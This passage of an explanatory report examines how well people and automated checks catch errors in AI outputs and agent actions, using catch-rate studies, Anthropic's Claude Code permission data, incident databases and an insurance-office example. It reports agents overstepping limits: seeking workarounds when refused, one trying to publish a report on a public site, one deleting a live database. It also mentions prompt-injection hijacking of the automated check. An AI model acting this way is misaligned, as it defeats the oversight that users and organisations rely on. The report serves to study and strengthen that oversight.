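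The amount of checking matters too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer because its effort is easy to limit. The reviewer had to find one wrong figure in each faulty draft, and could look up a fixed number of figures in the sources. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. In a separate test, the researchers told it that 3% of the drafts were faulty when the real share was 30%, and it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. There were only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and people may behave differently. But the result fits the doctors' complacency, and it suggests that a catch rate measured when reviewers have plenty of time won't hold when they are busy.

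### A government report with invented sources

Some sign-offs fail because nobody does the review. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether the computer system behind part of its welfare rules was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The government published Deloitte's report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

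The government learned of the report's errors from a journalist, who had heard about them from a welfare academic. Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show the academic had found that the report gave the wrong title for a real article and cited, on six pages, two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed.

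Deloitte later told the government that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. Completing a citation carries more risk than the word "formatting" suggests, because the model has to supply facts. Here, those facts went into a published report that the government had paid for as independent assurance. A reviewer could have checked each book in a library catalogue in a minute.

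In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The firm maintains that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but the department had warned that the errors risked undermining both.

The doctors read the drafts and missed the errors, whereas Deloitte skipped the review it was supposed to do, so the Deloitte case can't show how well the firm's reviewers perform when they do review. It does show that a review procedure, a senior firm's name and a paying client were not enough to stop an easily checked error. An outside reader who knew the subject noticed it.

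### What a draft leaves out

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than fabrications because the draft contains nothing to look up. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting. A reviewer can check a fabricated citation against the record, but finding a binding precedent that the draft omitted means redoing the research. The insurance handler has the same problem with a refusal letter that leaves out the plumber's second report.

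Biro and Ratwani describe another simulation in which two AI note-takers produced 44 draft notes from scripted consultations. The notes contained 127 errors, and the most common type was the omission of something discussed in the consultation.

Reviewers can find some of an output's omissions if they can compare it with the source. *From Process to Evidence* concludes that reviewing an output can't reveal its omissions even in principle, but that is true only if the reviewer sees just the output. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite one study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. They also note that the doctors who answered patient messages caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, about the same share as for other errors.

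AI reviewers are much worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues asked AI judges to score 500 pairs of clinical notes, where each pair had a sound note and a copy with one error. On a measure where 50% is chance, the judges scored 79% to 94% when the copy had something added or altered, and 50% to 63% when it had something removed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

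A reviewer who has the source may help most where automated checks are weakest. This doesn't apply to agents' commands, which usually go wrong because of what they contain.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

A coding agent such as Claude Code may need to run hundreds of commands in a session. For a long time, it asked the user's permission before running many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

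The 97% approval rate for commands, like the Spanish officers' 95% acceptance rate, doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The 39% for plans is good evidence that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't show that they caught more dangers in them, because someone can reject a safe plan just because they want a different design.

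Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different products show their users. Plans and before-and-after comparisons of a file carry the most information, while the most common prompt, a single line with the raw command, carries the least. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to escape the prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. Some reports involved both.

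Even when the prompt is clear, the handler may miss the danger because it can lie in earlier steps. Suppose the insurance agent asks to email a spreadsheet to a plumber. The request looks harmless unless the handler remembers that, twenty steps earlier, the agent copied other customers' addresses into the spreadsheet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that this makes agents' actions harder to approve than app permissions.

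To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers were told they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

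Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If a person had reviewed only the 116 commands that the check allowed, and performed as the testers did, they would have stopped six, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. Someone who sees only a few prompts might do better, however. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

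### How far to trust the comparison

With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The setting raises bigger doubts. Anthropic was testing its own product a week before making it the default for most subscribers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

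Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few people were consistently vigilant or many paid attention now and then. The difference matters because an organisation could give the job to vigilant people if it could find them. The drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, so some of it may reflect impatience rather than fatigue, if those who clicked fastest were the most likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

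Interpreting the 89% also requires a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't give one for the experiment. It says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken.

Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

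People were far more alert in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for one scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

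Several factors may explain why the two catch rates differ. Yan described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and participants saw 18 prompts rather than dozens. Unrequested actions also made up more than a third of the total, so participants had good reason to expect them. Neither figure applies to human review in general, so an office that wants to know its own catch rate has to measure it.

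Participants' sense of control did not reflect how much control they had. Yan let one group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. This group blocked about 20 points less than the people who approved everything individually, but felt just as much in control.

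The automated check has critics too. In a commentary titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check missed and asks for more independent confirmation. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through hidden instructions succeeded while auto mode was on. An outside researcher has since reported defeating the check, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Both results can be true, because a test with a fixed set of attacks doesn't show whether someone who keeps trying new ones will succeed.

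### Counting the errors that take effect

The calculation that compared the old and new models also works for comparing the two tiers:

errors that take effect = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the insurance office's model produces 10,000 letters a year and 2% of them are wrong. That makes 200 wrong letters. The number that reach policyholders depends on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong letters that take effect |
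|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumed, for careful handlers | 40 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | 173 |
| 89% | Anthropic's automated check | 22 |
| 0% | No check | 200 |

These numbers are only an illustration. The middle two rates come from tests with dangerous computer commands, and neither the testers nor the check would perform exactly the same on insurance letters.

The table still shows why a "reviewed" output need not be safer than an "automatic" one. The office with the check, which belongs to the automatic tier, sends out about an eighth as many wrong letters as the office in the drafted-then-reviewed tier whose handlers catch 13.6% of errors. If the handlers catch 80%, the difference is much smaller, and the office might reasonably keep them for other reasons.

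Relying on a handler's signature can lead an office to weaken its other controls, just as it can lead the office to accept a poor model. The office may skip the spending limits, testing or recall of letters that it would expect of an automatic system. If handlers catch 13.6% of errors, it would have given up those protections in exchange for preventing 27 errors out of 200.

The formula doesn't count the good outputs that a check stops. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,800 correct letters, it stops 98 of them along with the 178 wrong ones, and someone has to separate the two. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model selected which actions needed a person's approval. It selected all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the 11 that the user's tasks required. Participants then approved almost half of the unrequested actions. Blocking everything the model selected would have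 stopped all seven, but also the three required actions.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Among Yan's participants who approved each action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People may therefore prevent a larger share of the harm than of the errors, or a smaller share, as when 15 of the 20 doctors missed the ketoacidosis. The office should count serious errors separately and examine each one it missed.

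### What can replace approval of every item

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely control. Some users avoid both by giving standing permission for whole classes of commands. Better options exist, and most work well together because they fail in different ways.

Automated checks are most reliable on narrow questions with definite answers. Ordinary software can test whether a cited book exists, whether the claim number in a letter matches the file, and whether a payment is under £200. Broader questions need an AI reviewer, and how the office asks them matters. Fox and colleagues found that their AI reviewers did badly when asked whether anything was missing from a note, but better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one. The better of two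 versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones. On notes from real products, it flagged 44.2% of those in which earlier checking had found no errors, though some of these probably did have gaps. An office would need to tune such a check on its own letters rather than borrow another organisation's settings. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI, but these results do little to promote its business.

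Using several different models also helps. In Litvak's study, it raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But false alarms also accumulate as models are added, and Litvak didn't measure them.

Limits on access don't depend on anyone spotting an error, which is why Willison prefers them. An agent that can't open other customers' files can't leak them, even if it tries to follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes rules that block specific tools in every mode, as well as settings that restrict where the agent can read and write. It recommends running the agent without checks only in isolated environments.

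Limits on an agent have to cover the workarounds it might try as well as the expected way of doing the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way when someone refuses them permission, and that they can go beyond the task while staying within their permissions. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automated check stopped it, but the check would not have been needed if the agent had had no access to the public internet.

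Reversible actions leave time for a correction. Yan suggests a short countdown before an action takes effect, or a chance to undo it afterwards, instead of another prompt. The insurance office could hold each small payment for a day before releasing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people save their attention for the ones that can't. A delay helps only if someone or something checks the action during that time.

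Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take seriously. The insurance agent might propose to read the claim file, email the plumber for an invoice, and compare it with the policy. A handler can see at once that the plan doesn't mention the surveyor. But the agent may learn something halfway through that the plan doesn't account for, so the approval should cover only the listed steps and tools, and the agent should come back if it needs others. The 39% rejection rate makes this promising, but nobody has yet planted dangerous steps in plans and counted how many of them reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with commands.

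Sampling payments after they are made shows how many errors are getting through, though it can't stop them. If 1% of the small payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers can spend ten minutes on each sampled payment because there are only 300, and the office can use what they find to lower its limits or repair the check. Sampling during the one-day hold is better because the office can then stop the wrong payments it finds. The sample has to be random, because looking only at payments the check flagged would reveal nothing about the ones it missed.

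### When a person should still decide

Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and suggests its manual mode for sensitive work, even though it has shown that people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if reviewers get a few important decisions and the time to study them, rather than one more prompt among hundreds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) likewise treats human attention as a limited resource. A system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer can be safer than one that refers five hundred, because a reviewer who sees five hundred gets into the habit of clicking "approve".

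In Biro and Ratwani's note-taking study, doctors took almost four and a half minutes to correct each draft. At that pace, the insurance office would need about 750 hours to get through 10,000 letters, or 15 hours if it checked only the 200 largest refusals.

Refusals of insurance claims are good candidates for a human decision, because a wrongful refusal can leave a family without a kitchen for months and an apology doesn't undo that. A person should also decide when the law gives the policyholder a right to human involvement, when the choice depends on the organisation's priorities, or when the person knows something that isn't in the file.

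A person in that role needs more than the finished letter to catch errors. Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical details such as drug names so that doctors check them, which should help with wrong details but not with missing ones. To catch missing details, the handler could list the important facts from the claim file before opening the draft, as this approach improved Fox and colleagues' AI judges. Nobody has tested it on insurance handlers, but the office could try it on half of its seeded letters and compare the catch rates.

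## What is known about scope creep in AI agents

Scope creep is the gradual use of an AI agent's output or permissions for more than anyone approved. It can make a catch rate out of date, because the rate describes reviewers only at the time they were tested. An insurance office whose reviewers do well on a test in January may have its agent doing much more by December, with fewer people checking.

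Suppose the office starts its agent on a narrow job, in which it opens one claim file, notices that an invoice is missing and drafts an email to the plumber for a handler to approve. The handler soon tires of the prompts and clicks "don't ask again", so the agent needs fewer approvals. Someone widens its permissions to the whole claims database so it can look up one policy number, and never narrows them again. Handlers start leaving it to work through a queue overnight, so it runs unattended for longer. Then the fraud team finds the agent's old notes and puts them to a new use, picking customers to investigate.

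Any of these can happen without the others, and the evidence for them is very uneven. There are good figures on approvals and permissions because a company that sells an agent can count clicks and settings, but nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. There is less evidence on the length of runs and almost none on the reuse of outputs.

### Fewer approvals

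Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

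Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and the interruptions are evidence against the simplest explanation, that people stop watching once they trust the agent.

But Anthropic published the rates of automatic approval and interruption separately, so the users who interrupt may not be the ones who turned approvals off. Suppose 60 of 100 experienced users still approve each action manually and interrupt 15% of turns, while the other 40 approve everything automatically and never interrupt. If they all have the same number of turns, the averages are 40% automatic approval and 9% interruptions, close to what Anthropic found, even though 40 people have stopped supervising the agent.

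Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

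It is also unclear whether individual users became more relaxed about approvals as they gained experience. The experience data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most to approve everything from their first week.

Watching an agent can be a good substitute for approving its actions, but only if mistakes unfold slowly enough for someone to stop them. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. But users who stop approving each command may not lose much protection, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous ones. Nobody has measured how often people who watch and interrupt catch mistakes.

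Anthropic's data from other companies' agents point the same way but can't show a trend. In a sample of almost a million actions, Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These are upper limits on the involvement visible to Anthropic, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic can't see whether someone reviews the work later, and counting such reviews would raise the true figure.

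Since August, the trend in approvals has been a less clear sign of users' trust, because Anthropic made its automated check the default on most plans. A user who had never changed a setting could go from approving most actions to approving very few. Under the use tiers, a product update moved those actions from drafted-then-reviewed to automatic. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, which have many users who don't write code.

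### Wider permissions

An allow-rule is a permission, saved in a settings file, for the agent to run a certain kind of command without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

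Many of these rules are much broader than they look. A handler might let the office's agent run any Python program so that it can rename scanned documents, but a Python program can also delete the documents or send them to a stranger. Anthropic puts the share with rules like this at 43% and the share who allow any command at 5%, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect approved everything; otherwise, about half had.

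The growth figure also needs careful interpretation. The share of users with a rule can't keep rising by one point a week, because every user would have one within a year. The share can also rise without anyone becoming more trusting, because a rule stays in the file until someone deletes it. If 1% of users write their first rule each week and nobody removes one, the share rises by a point a week even though users' willingness to write rules hasn't changed. But permissions creep in this way, because a rule that made sense for one afternoon's work still applies months later, when its author may have forgotten it.

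Anthropic's automated check now limits the damage by ignoring the broadest rules while it is on. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

The prompts may be part of the cause. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automated check because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permissions altogether. Anthropic reported this single case in an article explaining why it was changing the default. The figures on rules come from the same article and describe what people had permitted rather than what agents did with that permission.

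### When permissions outlast their purpose

The best source of evidence of harm is the Carnegie Mellon study by Wang and colleagues. They searched 3,754 records in two public incident databases by product name, tag and title, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each candidate against news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. They use "agent" more broadly than most, so the incidents include chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents.

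These cases yielded 12 types of failure, and one incident can involve several. "High autonomy" means the agent took the lead, while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed.

| Stage | Type of failure | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| | Users can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
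| | Users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond the current request | 261 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices before the error affects something else | 152 | 38 |
| | Someone notices but has no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
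| | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Delegated authority extends beyond its original purpose | 44 | 28 |
| | Users become dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

The type closest to scope creep is overextended authority, with 44 incidents, or about 6%. It appears in 28 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (12%) and 16 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (4%). Wang and colleagues do not infer from this that autonomous agents overreach their permissions three times as often. They counted published reports, not how often agents fail, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

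The search also missed some reports. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they would have missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, though.

Only some of the 44 cases fit the idea of a permission that gradually outlives its purpose. Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Amazon's Kiro outage, described earlier, was more sudden. An engineer had high-level access for their own role, and the agent received that access along with a single job in December 2025.

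Wang and colleagues report that this was at least the second such disruption in a matter of months, and that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. Their details come from a database entry that summarises media reports, and they don't include an explanation from Amazon. The company might fairly blame whoever set up the access rather than the agent. Blame matters less for scope creep than it would in court, because either way the permission reached a user that nobody had approved for it.

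Incident reports are a poor source on how scope creep develops. Neither database records an agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether there was an approval step. The reports usually describe the day something broke, but the agent may have received the relevant permission a year earlier.

### Longer unattended runs

In late September 2025, one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had nearly doubled to about 45 minutes. It fell somewhat from mid-January.

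The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and Anthropic found that almost everything below the top 1% was stable. In Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns, so someone who runs five sessions a day would have one of these very long turns about every seven weeks.

Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain the increase, because it was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. It suggests that regular users were gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. To explain the later fall, it notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. A measure that changes this much with the mix of users is weak evidence about any one user's habits.

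Time is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent does alone, because a faster model can do more work in a shorter turn. Counting actions avoids this problem. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Users who seemed to be experts set off about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices.

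The more actions an agent takes, the more likely it is to make a mistake. In the February sample from other companies' agents, about 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of ten actions would have about an 8% chance of including at least one, and a run of a hundred would have a 55% chance. Real agents don't spread them evenly, since some tasks involve no irreversible actions, but the office's overnight queue of emails would involve many.

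The February study tracks one organisation, Anthropic, over time. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they were paying less attention. The higher success rate supports the first explanation, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

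By 2026, Anthropic's staff couldn't have read everything their agents produced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read it all. By August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the reading estimate comes from the average amount of text per session. The estimate is plausible because the agent in the 400,000-session study wrote about 2,400 words per turn, so four turns produce 9,600 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes 40 minutes to read, and 30 such sessions would take 20 hours.

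Staff spend about 22% of their time managing AI agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian. That is about nine hours of a 40-hour week. A non-technical employee who spent all nine hours reading would get through less than half of the agents' output.

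Much of an agent's output is working notes, and nobody expects a manager to read every draft a colleague throws away, so half of the work isn't necessarily going unchecked in any way that matters. The finding does show that even a conscientious person couldn't read all of it.

Delays create pressure to relax oversight further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of delays in sessions come from agents waiting for a person. A manager who sees that number will want agents to ask fewer questions, and the quickest way to achieve that is to give them more standing permissions.

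Anthropic is an unusual workplace because it makes the agent and has strong reasons to use it heavily. Bot Mutiny notes that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing ahead of a possible stock market listing. Still, the reading figure is among the few that cover people who don't write software for a living, and a company trying to sell agents gains little from advertising that people can't keep up with them.

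### Old outputs put to new uses

People are using Claude Code for new kinds of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Anthropic found that the fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and law.

But that is a change in what people ask the agent to do. It doesn't show that anyone reused a summary for a purpose it wasn't written for, as the office's payments team did with the claim score. A lawyer who asks for a contract analysis has deliberately chosen a new use and can decide how much checking it needs. When someone new starts using an old output, the person who first approved that output may never find out.

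Anthropic is the company best placed to count approvals, but its logs don't show how outputs are used afterwards. It has only a limited view of the systems its customers build around the model, and it can't reliably link their separate requests into sessions. In its study of expertise, it couldn't tell whether people used the code a session produced or threw it away.

Interviews might help show how often AI outputs are put to new uses, but the largest recent set concerns other questions. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, mainly reports that employers made few layoffs but hired less, and that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. A report is likely to acquire new readers during a reorganisation, so the second finding is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how many outputs changed use.

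There appears to be no published estimate, for agents or any other kind of AI, of how often an output approved as advice later triggers an automatic action. The available evidence is experience from older systems, including the undeclared consumers that Google's engineers warned about, and single incidents such as Copilot's stored repositories.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

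So far, creep has meant changes in what the agent does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing the agent changes too, because "oversight degrades the overseer".

One argument is that overseeing an agent is difficult because the person approving its actions has to remember its plan, follow text that arrives faster than they can read, and foresee what each step might lead to. Most requests are routine, so people start approving them quickly. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept their skills sharp. When something goes wrong, the overseer is out of practice and has lost track of what the agent was doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, writing about operators of industrial plants.

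Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder.

The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiments. Some of the research it cites is only loosely related, such as early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In one of the more closely related studies, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests.

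The data from Claude Code support part of this. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's tester experiment suggests that people's attention fades during a long session. But that is tiredness within a day, which a break might cure, and the result doesn't show whether skills decline over months.

The autonomy study neither confirms nor refutes Mitchell and colleagues' argument. If overseeing an agent steadily wore people down, the heaviest users should interrupt it less, but they interrupt it more. Still, five months may be too short for skills to fade, and frequent interruptions aren't necessarily good ones.

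It would matter a great deal if expertise faded. Among Anthropic's sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Some Anthropic employees worry about losing the skills they need to criticise code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These employees know the work, but people are poor judges of their own abilities, and the success rates compare different users rather than the same user before and after a year with an agent.

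The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected include one from outside software. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last journey, the system was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. He probably learned from months of good performance that he could look away, but a single fatal crash can't show how many other drivers stayed alert.

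Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people aren't adapting, and the experienced users who interrupt more may be an example of it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as potential and don't measure it.

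In a fair test, researchers would plant errors of the same difficulty in the same people's work every few months and compare their catch rate with that of colleagues who regularly do the task without AI. If both groups caught fewer errors over time, the cause would be something other than the agent.

### Advice that comes to settle decisions

None of these studies measures whether an agent's advice gradually replaces decisions people once made themselves. The closest figures are on who makes decisions in Claude Code sessions. Another model read the transcripts and attributed about 70% of planning decisions (such as what to build and when it was finished) to the user and about 80% of execution decisions (such as which files to change) to the agent.

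Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to do and the agent deciding how. That division of labour is probably safe for a lot of programming, but in the analyst trial, choices that look like execution, such as how to measure productivity, largely determined the final recommendation. A transcript also can't show what a user would have chosen if the agent had suggested something else.

Agents have plenty of opportunity to influence users' choices. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches it has proposed. Each of these stops counts as human involvement, but the agent wrote the options. Nobody has published how often users pick the option the agent recommends, or whether they do so more often after a year.

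Independent evidence on reliance over time is scarce and mixed. A 2025 study by Sarkar, which Anthropic cites, found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. That could reflect growing reliance or better judgment about what to ask for. In Virginia, by contrast, the risk score's influence on sentences seemed to decline over the years. That score was a much simpler tool, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always rely on advice more over time.

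An agent's advice may strongly influence decisions from the start, without any gradual creep. The analysts gave way to the agent within about an hour, in a single session. An office that measured a large advice effect at the end of its first year could easily blame a slow loss of vigilance, even if the effect had been just as large on the first morning. To tell the difference, it would have to run the coin-flip test when it introduces the agent and repeat it every few months with the same staff and new claims of similar difficulty. It would also need to test some newcomers each time, since better advice from the agent could also lead experienced staff to follow it more often.

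## Noticing a change of use and reclassifying

The tier an office gave an output in January may be wrong by December. Nothing alerts the office when a handler stops opening claim files or another team finds a useful column in a database, so it has to look for these changes itself, starting with the easiest tests.

### Five tests, from cheap to disruptive

**Access logs** help keep the flow map current. Once a month, someone lists every account that read the claim score and checks that each one is on the map. This takes perhaps an hour and finds new readers, such as a script that the fraud team wrote. It misses private spreadsheets and can miss a new use by an existing reader. If the payments team already reads the scores for a monthly report, its account will already be on the map when the team starts using them to pay claims. The number of reads is a better clue to such a change, because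 a payment rule reads the score for every small claim.

**Override rates and review times** are also easy to record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for reviews that take no longer when the work is more complex. A handler who spends four minutes on a £300 claim and four on a £30,000 claim probably isn't reading the second file in full. It is also a warning sign if a reviewer doesn't ask for more information when more is at stake. These records can only raise suspicion, since handlers may also get faster because the drafts have improved.

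Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, but someone has to invent plausible mistakes, and handlers have to read claims that aren't real. If a file takes 12 minutes to read, 100 seeded claims take 20 hours. The main risk is that a seeded mistake takes effect, so the office needs a separate block that stops every seeded letter after the handler signs it.

**Deciding before seeing the advice** shows how often the advice changes the outcome. On a random sample of claims, handlers read the file and record a decision before they see the score. Suppose they disagree with the score on 20 of 100 sampled claims, but override it on only two of every 100 ordinary claims. The score is probably changing the decision on about 18 claims in 100. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about eight points. The coin-flip test of the advice effect is more exact, but this method works on live claims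 and needs only one version of the advice. It takes extra time, and people who have written down a decision may defend it even when the advice is better. Handlers may also resent it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

**A planned withdrawal** means switching the score off for a day or a week to see what stops working. The payment rule stalls, the owner of the private spreadsheet complains, and the manager learns whether handlers can still judge an exclusion by themselves. This test can find dependencies that no log records, but it is the most disruptive. A hospital shouldn't switch off a sepsis score that nurses rely on. It could instead have nurses sort past cases without the score. A short withdrawal also misses a quarterly report, and a program that reuses the last score it received will keep running.

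There is little evidence for this routine, because Mitchell and colleagues based their suggestions on research into automation and human judgment rather than on trials with people overseeing agents.

### Why override rates mislead

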